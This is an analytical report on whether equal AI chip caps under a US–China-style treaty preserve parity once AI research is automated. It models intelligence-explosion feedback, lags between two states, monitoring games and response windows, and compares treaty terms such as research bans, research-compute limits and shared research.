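- They start with 1.4, from image recognition.
- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after a model's initial training.
- They lower it to 3, because experiment compute no longer grows.
- They lower it to 1.7, because researchers can no longer pick the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware makes available.
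- They lower it to 1.2, because returns will probably worsen as software improves.

Each adjustment is defensible, but several are larger than the gap between the final figure and the threshold. The adjustment for fixed experiment compute matters most. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of a leading company's research spending. If compute's share of spending reflects its importance to research, *r* should fall to a third of its value when compute stops growing, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduce their estimate by only a quarter. With the larger reduction, their final figure would be about 0.5 rather than 1.2.

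The rate of software progress is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. Many estimates of *r* assume threefold, so correcting them would make an explosion look more likely. But if much of the measured progress came from using a few methods in ever larger training runs, a state with capped chips couldn't repeat it. Given both points, the essay concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author previously thought, but still possible.

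Tadepalli objects that a single *r* treats many mediocre researchers as a substitute for one excellent researcher. In his model, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI must improve in two ways. It has to perform a growing share of the tasks, or the remaining human work will limit progress. It also has to do each task with less compute, or the fixed supply of chips will leave less for each task as AI takes on more of them. Each kind of improvement has its own returns, and both must exceed 1.

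His central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations. That figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it isn't a forecast of a 49% chance. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of assumed rates of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Better measurements of efficiency could therefore narrow the dispute considerably, but for now the evidence fits values of *r* both above and below 1.

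### How fast and how far progress could go

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens once AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that software improvements alone would then produce at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce at least ten years' worth.

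Most of that speed comes from the initial jump when research is automated, rather than from the feedback loop that follows. In the median case, software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast, and the first doubling takes about 11 days. With the other inputs also at their medians, the equations imply that the loop adds only about a sixth to this pace before progress starts to slow, roughly three months later. A large one-off jump could therefore greatly affect parity even without runaway acceleration.

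In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a much stronger feedback loop. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates and calculate that, without other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Each doubling of software would take 76% as long as the last.

Their average *r* is about 1.4, only slightly above Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. The large difference in speed comes mainly from how much a bigger workforce helps. Doubling the research workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast in Chan and colleagues' calculation, but only about 1.2 times as fast in Davidson and Houlden's. With the smaller effect and an *r* of 1.4, software would have to double about 40 times, instead of eight or nine, before progress became ten times as fast. Ho and Whitfill themselves call it unrealistic for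 twice as many researchers to produce more than twice the progress, so the year and a half is probably too short.

Training time could also slow the loop. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, and a new model can't help with research until its training has finished. Developers could improve existing models without retraining them, or use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a developer uses a 30-fold efficiency gain to cut training time to one-third and increase effective compute tenfold. When Davidson and Houlden include retraining, their results barely change.

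Some models of AI progress reach infinity on a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this can happen only if the time taken by each round of the self-improvement loop (the "generation time") shrinks towards zero, however large each improvement is. A minimum training time would prevent that, but progress could still accelerate indefinitely, so this minimum would not by itself protect a follower from a widening gap.

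Software must also have limits, because no program running on a pocket calculator could match a top scientist. Davidson and Houlden place the limit on efficiency between six and 16 factors of ten above that of the first AI that can automate all AI research. They estimate that training such an AI would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses while learning, then guess how far better design and data could improve on the brain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that an intelligence explosion could increase efficiency 100,000-fold, slightly below that range. Nobody has observed a gain this large at a fixed level of capability, so both figures are highly speculative.

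### Two states on the same path

None of these models shows what happens to a second state with the same chips. The following derivation is this report's own. It assumes that both states have fully automated AI research, divide the same fixed number of chips in the same way and don't affect each other's progress. If *S* is the level of a state's software, its pace of progress depends only on *S*:

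d*S*/d*t* = *f*(*S*)

The function *f* is the same for both states, so both take the same time to get from any level of software to any higher one. If State A reaches a certain level six months before State B, it will also reach every higher level six months before State B.

The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. In this case, with equal chips, it stays at six months whether *r* is above or below 1, even if there is an explosion.

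The capability gap is how far apart the two states are at a given moment, and it can change even when the lag doesn't. By the earlier *g*^*t* rule, a six-month lag leaves the leader ahead by a factor equal to the square root of a year's efficiency gain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the effective compute used in AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the gap can also be expressed in months of progress at that rate.

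| Software progress in a year | Leader's efficiency advantage with a six-month lag | Equivalent lead at recent rates of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.7 times | About 3 months |
| Tenfold | 3.2 times | 6 months |
| Hundredfold | 10 times | 12 months |

A hundredfold gain in one year is not an extreme assumption for automated research. On a logarithmic scale, it is twice the pace of a tenfold gain and about four times the pace of a threefold gain. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software progress becomes eight times as fast.

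When *r* is above 1, the leader improves by a larger factor in each successive six months, so its advantage grows while the lag stays fixed. When *r* is exactly 1, the advantage is constant, and when *r* is below 1, it eventually shrinks.

The lead may shrink too late to help the follower, however. In one of Forethought's examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. If software efficiency was doubling every six months in both states before automation, and State B is six months behind, State A is twice as efficient as State B when State A automates. By the time State B automates, State A is about 14 times as efficient. Its advantage doesn't fall back to two times until about 20 months after State A automated.

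If *r* is 3, under the same equation State A's software improves without limit in less than three months. Real software has limits, and State A might reach them before State B had automated its AI research at all. State A's lead could then be the full difference between the first fully automated researchers and the best possible software. State B would reach the same limits six months after State A, and the gap would close. Whether that would matter depends on what State A had done during those six months.

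*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario with the same pattern on a different scale. An index of capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half and three months to cover the second. A state following the same path exactly six months behind would trail by 0.06 at the start but by about 0.7 when the leader reached 1. Computing power doubles every six months in this scenario, so a capped state would probably accelerate less.

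Ord reaches a similar conclusion without a two-state model. He argues that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind. His generation time, the time it takes to build each new generation of AI, helps explain why. A follower six months behind is two generations behind if each generation takes three months, but six generations behind if each takes one month.

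### How human talent can fix the lag

The lag in these examples starts at six months, but the actual starting lag would depend on how fast each state reached full automation. A difference in human talent could have a lasting effect by changing that speed.

Suppose State B will reach State A's present level in six months. From that level, State A needs 12 more months of human-paced research to automate AI research fully. State B has fewer good researchers and works at half the pace, so it needs 24 months. State A therefore finishes 12 months from now and State B finishes in 30, so the lag grows from six months to 18.

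After that, both states depend on automated researchers running on equal chips, and State B is no longer slowed by its shortage of people. The lag stops growing, but nothing in the model makes it shrink. An 18-month lag gives State A about 32 times State B's efficiency if progress is tenfold per year, and 1,000 times if it is hundredfold.

The equalising argument is therefore correct in that automation can stop a talent shortage from delaying a state further. But the capability gap can still widen, as the dividing argument concludes, because each month of delay now means more missed progress.

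AI tools that fall short of full automation could shorten State B's final lag. If they doubled the pace of research in both countries from State A's present level onwards, State A would need six months and State B 12, and the final lag would be 12 months rather than 18. Good tools would help State B most during this period, while its shortage of people was still adding to its lag. If State A had much better tools than State B, the lag would grow instead.

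The switch to automated research might also be less complete than the example assumes. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, although the human share keeps shrinking. If the remaining human work held research back, the state with more researchers would keep moving faster and the lag would keep growing. But in 80% of his simulations, AI efficiency limited long-run progress more than the remaining human work did. That favours a roughly constant lag, provided both states can make their AI systems equally efficient.

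### What breaks the symmetry

The lag stays constant only if both states progress at the same speed from any given level of software. Several things could make their speeds differ.

Under a cap on total chips, a state could still take chips from customers and give them to research. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, doubling both the chips that run automated researchers and the chips that run experiments makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. If only State A did this, State B would need about 18 months to repeat each year of State A's progress, adding about six months to its lag each time. If only State B did it, it could eliminate a six-month lag in about a year.

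**Different starting hardware.** A state that had more chips before the treaty may have trained a model that its rival can't quickly reproduce under the cap. Suppose State A trained its best model on four million chips, and the treaty then limits both states to one million. State B could train for four times as long or make its training four times as efficient. If methods improve threefold a year, the efficiency gain would take about 15 months. State A could use its better model for research throughout that time.

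A cap that rises over time would have the opposite effect. State B would reach each level of software later than State A, but with more chips than State A had at that level, so it would pass through that level faster. If both states' chip allowances grew enough to double their research capacity every year, a six-month lag would shrink to less than three months after a year. The capability gap might not shrink with it, because both states would make more progress each month. Still, a drawback of a permanently frozen cap is that the follower never gets the benefit of having more chips than the leader had at the same level.

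State B's lag shrinks if it can learn from State A's discoveries, and State A can limit this by keeping them secret. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure without gaining a durable lead in capability. The spread of methods and models is a plausible reason, but the comparison comes from a time when people did most AI research and companies released many of their best models.

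**Interference.** State A might use its lead to slow State B down, for example by sabotaging its data centres with cyberattacks. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. A rival that fears this could threaten or attack first. The derivation leaves out these risks, so a constant lag doesn't mean State B would be safe while it caught up.

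*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that a decisive lead would be so easy to establish. AI might be decisive against a rival with much weaker systems but not against one only slightly behind, and progress may consist of many small steps, none of which is decisive on its own. This argument is good if progress is slow, because a rival six months behind then has AI of nearly the same quality. It is much weaker if software improves a hundredfold or more in a year, because a state only a few months behind may then be more than slightly behind in capability. The paper accepts that AI systems that kept finding more efficient algorithms could produce substantial leads, particularly if the gains did not soon diminish.

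## What equal chips leave unequal, and how long a rival has to respond

A state can own the same number of chips as its rival, trail it by only six months and still have much weaker AI. Two governments that want parity therefore have to decide which of four things a treaty should make equal.

| Parity in | What the two states share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Computing capacity | Models, methods, people and how each state uses its chips |
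| Research capacity | The amount of AI research they can do in a month | How capable their AI already is |
| Capability | What their best AI systems can do today | How fast those systems are improving |
| Response windows | The time each has to detect and answer the other's breakout | Which state is ahead |

Research capacity combines people, automated researchers and the chips that run experiments. A breakout is when a state leaves the agreement, or secretly breaks it, to gain a decisive advantage. The response window is the time the other state has to detect the breakout and respond before the advantage becomes decisive.

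### Equal chips, unequal positions

Suppose States A and B each have one million chips and 5,000 human researchers, but only State A has a model that can do research with little help. If copies of that model do the work of 50,000 people, State A has the equivalent of 55,000 researchers and State B has 5,000. The two states' models might be almost equally good at translation or medical questions, so a broad test of capability could miss the difference.

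Now suppose both states have the same model, but State A puts 50% of its chips into making AI more capable and State B only 5%. The 50% is Gan's assumption for a developer at full speed. The 5% comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress. It suggests that American companies could be required to use at least 70% of their chips to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable.

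If the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, as Gan assumes, State A advances about 3.2 times as fast, and the two states are equal in capability only on the first day. The difference may be smaller, because safety research can also teach developers how to build better models. The AI Futures Project assumes this is worth another 5% of the chips, which would make State A about 2.2 times as fast.

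State B could speed up by moving chips back to research, but in a crisis it would matter how long that took. Suppose two states have the same chips and the same models, and each uses 20% of its chips for research. State A's government can requisition the rest within days, while State B has to wait six months for customers' contracts to expire. If State A raises its research share to 80%, its pace doubles. Even if State B notices at once, it can't respond for six months, and in that time State A makes as much progress as it would have made in 12 months at the old pace. If State B raised its share first instead, State A could match it within days of noticing.

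### A follower's progress in Gan's model

Gan quantifies how long a rival has to respond by modeling a pause between a leading and a following country, like one that the AI Futures Project has proposed for the United States and China. Under that plan, the two countries would stop at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040.

In Gan's model, complying means that both countries stop all research that makes AI more capable. Safety research continues, and their chip stocks keep growing. A chip cap does roughly the opposite, because it stops hardware growth and lets research continue. Gan's results therefore don't apply directly to a cap, but the equations can show what a cap would change.

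The follower's rate of progress has two parts:

d*F*_B/d*t* = *R*_B + *δ*(*F* − *F*_B)

Here *F* is the leader's capability and *F*_B is the follower's. *R*_B is the follower's own research, which speeds up as its computing power grows and its models improve. The second part is diffusion, the spread of methods or models from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the remaining gap each month and stops when the two are level.

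The AI Futures Project similarly argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal.

If the leader halts, diffusion is fast at first and fades as the gap closes, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mainly through its own research. With constant research speeds, the catch-up time is:

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

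The ratio *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, measured at the moment of the halt. A follower that is six months behind and gets about 80% of its progress from diffusion at that point has a *u* of about 3.9 and needs 12 months to catch up. It closes about 41% of the gap in the first three months and about 12% in the last three. These figures require a diffusion rate of about 13% a month. In the full model, 10.6% is enough because the follower's research accelerates.

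Gan assumes both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, taking them from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and works backwards to the amount of diffusion that would produce them. In the simple version, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lag were four months, but 58% if it were eight. Anyone who doubts that Chinese laboratories get four-fifths of their progress from American ones therefore has reason to doubt the 12 months too.

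### A shrinking response window

The leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If restarting is instant, the leader has 12 months to notice a secret advance that begins on the first day of the pause.

The time to respond shrinks as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause. A follower that cheats later therefore has more chips to use, while the leader's capability stays the same. The catch-up time, which is the clock in the paper's title, falls to 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two years. A monitoring system that takes ten months to find a secret programme would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though the gap between the two countries had not changed.

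Gan treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes it, but in the main example the loss can be temporary. If the leader pauses for the full 36 months while the follower cheats, the follower overtakes it. The leader still reaches the top of the capability scale first, because the follower gets no more diffusion once it is ahead and its own research is slow. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

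### The monitoring needed to deter a breakout

Gan treats the decision to comply as a game. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks out and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In Gan's game, this is true only with enough monitoring, and even then a country should race if it expects its rival to race.

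If the leader discovers a secret advance in time, it restarts its own research and the cheater gets only the 1.0 of an open race. A breakout stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery within the window reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance of at least one finding in a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). Setting this to 32% gives the least monitoring that deters:

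*m* = 0.383/*w*

Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed. With a 12-month window, *m* is 0.032, or about one finding every 31 months on average.

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At the price Gan chose, 1.5 buys 0.056 findings a month, which is enough only if the window is at least 6.9 months. Voluntary cooperation breaks down after month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls below that minimum. Halving the price of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If the leader needed a month to restart, cooperation would break down earlier, after month 14.8.

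A government might want far more protection than this. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that does break out still succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for in the example.

Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration and had no data to estimate them. The game also has no false alarms, which real inspectors would face. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The link between a short window and expensive deterrence is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

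### Why equal chips shorten the window

The follower in Gan's main example is very weak on its own. Its research is as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow, and it keeps up mainly through diffusion. A state under an equal chip cap would be in a much stronger position. Gan also works out what happens when the follower relies less on diffusion and has more computing power of its own:

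| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after 24 months | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | 18.9 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 2.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | Never |
| 0% | 1.00 (equal computing power) | 4.4 months | 1.2 months | Never |

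A follower that starts six months behind but has the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4 months. It makes the same progress faster than the leader did because it has more computing power than the leader had at the time. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The 4.4-month figure assumes no diffusion, and the follower would catch up sooner if it could also copy some of the leader's methods.

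A treaty that equalises chips therefore leaves the leader with less time. Under Gan's assumptions, for an agreement to be possible at the start, the leader would need to be at least 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal computing power, but only 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter of the leader's computing power.

Equal chips would also leave the leader less room to slow down on its own. In the main example, the leader can put as little as 0.86% of its computing power into capability research without the follower ever passing it. If the follower's research were as fast as the leader's at full speed, the leader would have to put in 50%, which is full speed, to avoid ever being passed.

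When two countries have the same capability and the same computing power, neither has to catch up, so a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. If any lead at all is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. An agreement can hold only if a lead must be long to be decisive. At Gan's baseline price, a required lead of six months is too short. If the cheater needs a nine-month lead, the agreement can hold until month 5.7, and if it needs 12 months, until month 12.4. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a slight lead may not be decisive, which is also a reason to think that near-equals could reach an agreement.

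### What a chip cap would change

All these windows shrink because the countries keep adding chips during the pause. For two equal countries, Gan gives the window after *d* months as:

*τ* = (1/*γ*) ln[1 + (*e*^(*γΔ*) − 1)*e*^(−*γd*)]

Here *Δ* is the lead that makes a breakout decisive, in months of full-speed research from the start of the pause, and *γ* is the growth rate of research capacity. (Gan uses "research capacity" more narrowly, for the effect of research compute alone.) If a cap stops this growth and nothing else raises research capacity, *γ* goes to zero. In that limit, *e*^(*γΔ*) − 1 approaches *γΔ*, *e*^(−*γd*) approaches 1, and the window approaches *Δ*, whatever the value of *d*. If a decisive lead takes 12 months to open on the first day of the treaty, it still takes 12 months five years later.

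The cap has a similar effect on a follower with equal chips, whose catch-up time would stay at six months instead of starting at 4.4 months and falling. (It would be about five months if the leader's chip stock had been growing at Gan's rate while it built its lead.) Six months is still less than the 6.9 months an agreement needs at the baseline price of monitoring. At half that price, an agreement needs only 3.4 months. The equations imply that this agreement would fail after about five months if hardware grows, but would have no set end date if hardware is fixed.

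These gains depend on the cap holding. If the follower secretly used four times as many chips for its research as the leader had used, it would catch up in three months instead of six.

Even if nobody hid a chip, software progress would again limit how long a rival has to respond, because better methods can raise research capacity much as extra chips would. A treaty could ban work on more capable models and still allow work that makes existing ones run more efficiently. The AI Futures Project accepts that people would keep improving inference efficiency even under its simplest proposal, a pause in which companies use all their chips to serve customers. It also warns that companies might generate training data early and save it.

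The table applies Gan's equation to two equal countries with capped chips. It assumes that a gain in efficiency raises research capacity as much as the same growth in chips would, and that a decisive lead would initially take 12 months to open.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Window at the start | Window after 12 months | Window after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
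| Threefold | 12 months | 7.7 months | 4.8 months |
| Fourfold | 12 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months |
| Tenfold | 12 months | 5.4 months | 2.0 months |

A fourfold gain has the same effect as the chip growth Gan assumes, so at that rate the cap would not give a rival any more time to respond.

Under a treaty that capped chips but left all research legal, the honest state would also keep improving. Suppose two equal states sign such a treaty and one secretly doubles its research chips. Davidson and Houlden's equations imply that its software would then improve about 1.5 times as fast. If a tenfold lead in efficiency is decisive, the cheater needs about four years to gain it when the honest state's software becomes three times as efficient each year, two years when it becomes ten times as efficient, and one year when it becomes a hundred times as efficient. The honest state's window to respond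 would be short but constant if progress were fast and steady, and would keep shrinking if automated research kept accelerating.

### Signing before or after automation

A follower with fewer chips usually gains by signing early. Suppose State A has four times as many chips as State B and is six months ahead. Under the square-root rule, State A progresses twice as fast. If the two states sign an equal cap now, State B stays about six months behind. If they wait a year, State B makes half as much progress as State A in that time and ends up 12 months behind. With tenfold software progress a year, the delay raises State A's efficiency advantage from about three times to ten times.

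Diffusion would slow this drift, and State B might prefer to wait if its chip industry were growing fast enough to overtake State A's. But if State A automates its research during that year and State B doesn't, State B will fall much further behind by waiting.

State A has the opposite incentive if it cares only about its lead. An equal cap takes away one of its main strengths before automation but weakens it less afterward, because more of its lead is then in software. The cap would also protect that lead, since State B could no longer make up for weaker automated researchers by buying more chips. State A may therefore become willing to sign just as State B loses interest.

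The American government may already be weighing the value of waiting. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement as central to the American debate over technology controls on China.

State A still has reasons to sign early. It can't be sure that it will automate first, or that its rival won't steal the result. A research restriction would also be easier to check while most research still depended on people. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that a rival that sees itself falling behind may attack while it still can. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could start with rules for its own companies, but wants the country to move to international limits as early as possible.

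Gan's game gives another reason not to wait until one side is clearly winning. In the main example, each country expects half of the control over the future if they race, and a pause preserves those shares. If automation raised the leader's expected share to 60%, the follower's payoff from complying would fall from 2.5 to 2.14, while its payoff from a successful breakout would stay at 3.2. The follower would then have more to gain by cheating and less reason to pay for monitoring. The agreement could hold only until month 2.9, rather than month 18.9 with equal shares.

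### The argument that China will refuse second place

*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be ready to back its offer with a threat.

In their 2025 article, the two had explained why second place is so dangerous. A country with an unassailable military advantage from AI could destroy its rival in a war. A promise of peace would not remove that danger, because the leading country could change its mind.

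An equal chip cap could produce the kind of deal that Salib expects China to reject. Equal chips can keep a follower's lag constant after AI research is automated, so China could stay second until the treaty ended or software reached its limits, unless American methods spread to it. A pause like Gan's would also keep China behind, by freezing the gap.

Goldstein and Salib would give both countries the same models and roughly equal computing power to run them. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a leader could let its rival catch up at once. They recognise that a leader might secretly keep a better model for itself, so they propose a joint laboratory, the best in the world, to ensure that neither country has a better model of its own. An equal chip cap would equalise only computing power. It would also require far less of the leader than their plan, under which the leader would give up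 its lead altogether.

Chinese reactions to American proposals in September 2026 fit Salib's prediction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the AI industry to slow down but had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them. The Chinese government responded with hostility (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts told the state newspaper Global Times that both sides of the American debate over a slowdown wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). But Amodei's proposal would have kept China short of chips, so these reactions are weaker evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer of equal hardware.

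The AI Futures Project's plan for a pause would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks these are the concessions most likely to make the plan unacceptable in Washington, but that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

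A shared fear of catastrophe could make both governments more flexible about who comes first. In Gan's game, this fear accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating, because Gan assumes that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and a mutual pause only 10%. If both governments put the risk at 10% whether they raced or paused, the same formulas would require a response window of about 49 months instead of 6.9. No window in Gan's examples is longer than 18 months.

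Neither government showed much of this fear in public before the September summit. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). These statements may not reveal what either government believes, and the two agreed to a dialogue on AI later that month.

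## Treaty terms that address automated research

An equal chip cap lets each state spend its chips on automated research, so better software can keep the leader ahead. Negotiators could add terms covering the research itself. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would ban research that makes AI more capable, limit the share of computing power spent on it, require both sides to publish it, or set chip caps low enough to slow it. Most of their proponents want to delay or prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. They focus less on parity between two states, and at least one proponent does not want parity.

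### Banning research that makes AI more capable

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. The regime that Barnett describes, with its training limits and monitored data centres, comes from this draft. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. The rules for a training run depend on how many arithmetic operations it uses.

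| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology |

A state could continue to run its existing models, but could use no more than 10^23 further operations to improve any one of them. Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform 10^22 operations in about a week, so the largest unmonitored cluster would need about two years to perform 10^24.

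The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training spread across many small sites, and into better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this work to forbid and which only to monitor. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think training limits would fail without it. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10^22 operations will achieve after about four years what takes 10^24 when the treaty is signed, and nobody has to report a run that small. At 60-fold a year, the top of the range Barnett cites, this would take less than 14 months. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the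 threefold rate. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could recover from a failure in their systems for monitoring hardware.

A ban would keep the gap between two states roughly where it was at signing. Both could keep running their existing models, but the state with weaker models couldn't legally train equally capable ones if that took more than 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues say their treaty would cede the American technological lead, presumably because the United States could no longer use its extra chips and researchers to extend that lead.

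Automated research has made one of the draft's assumptions out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models probably couldn't advance AI much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. According to Anthropic, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by September 2026, so a treaty signed now would also need checks on inference. A state that broke the ban would also gain more than one that broke a stand-alone chip cap, because a rival that complied with the ban would be making no progress.

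### Limiting the share of chips used for research

A milder rule would let research continue but limit its share of each state's chips. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives the example of requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research and development (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The project's stricter proposal for American companies would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable.

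If a treaty limited research to the same share of each state's chips, two states with equal chips would also have equal hardware for research, and neither could gain a sudden advantage by moving chips from serving customers to research. AI progress would also slow in both states. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) estimates that with a tenth of the research compute, an intelligence explosion would be about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relation holds for smaller cuts, a state that cut research from 50% of its chips to 20% would progress about half as fast.

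A limit that slows research equally in both states doesn't by itself close the gap between them. Suppose State B is six months behind State A, and a limit makes research six times slower in both. State B now needs three years to reach State A's present level, but State A also takes six times as long to make each new gain. The limit does give State B more time to learn from State A's methods or respond to a breakout.

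A tight limit on chips for research could restore some of the advantage of having more human researchers. In the earlier example, State A had 10,000 human researchers and State B had 1,000, but adding 50,000 automated researchers to each side cut State A's advantage to less than 1.2 to one. Suppose instead that each state may use only 5% of its million chips for research and splits that 5% evenly between automated researchers and experiments. At four chips per copy, each state can run 6,250 automated researchers, so State A has 2.2 times as many human and automated researchers combined as State B.

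A limit could also take effect at a set level of automation instead of on a set date. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to define the word by proposing thresholds for automated research that is likely to pose severe risks. Once a developer crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, new applications or safety work. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under this system than it does today, and doesn't argue that the risks already justify a slowdown.

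For parity, a threshold has a large advantage over a fixed date, because the leader reaches it first. Suppose State A crosses the threshold six months before State B and then has to work at a sixth of its old speed. State B keeps its full speed during those six months, while State A makes only one month's worth of progress. By the time both are under the limit, State A's lead has shrunk from six months of full-speed progress to one. (State B still needs six months to cover that distance at the slower pace, so its calendar lag hasn't changed.)

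The two states would have to agree on when someone had crossed the threshold. That may be hard because even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, couldn't tell whether the company's progress was just above or just below twice the old pace. IFP doesn't intend its plan to produce parity. It recommends joint guidelines with China, but also tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the American lead.

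The main difficulty with any limit on research is that serving customers and doing research can be the same activity. A company that rents out a coding agent is serving a customer, even if the customer uses the agent to improve another AI model.

### Sharing the research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a year-by-year scenario that the project recommends but does not predict. In it, the two countries open their research to each other, and their agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) lists the plan's first principle as a ban on rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research.

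*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how this would work. The two countries find as many AI chips as they can, an estimated 98.5% of the total, and move them into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. They then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. AI companies keep training and selling models below the ceiling.

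Developers would also have to reveal nearly everything about how they build AI. Cotra describes this "total research transparency" in *total research transparency would be nice*, a July 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Roughly speaking, anyone could see whatever any AI researcher could see and run any experiment a researcher could run. Model weights, customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay protected.

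Publication would remove most of a leader's advantage in methods. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and State B is six months behind, State A's methods are about 3.2 times as efficient. State B could start using those methods as soon as State A published them. It would need perhaps three months to train a new model, but the two would then stay roughly level as long as State A published each new discovery promptly. A shared ceiling would also help, because State A would have to wait there for State B to catch up.

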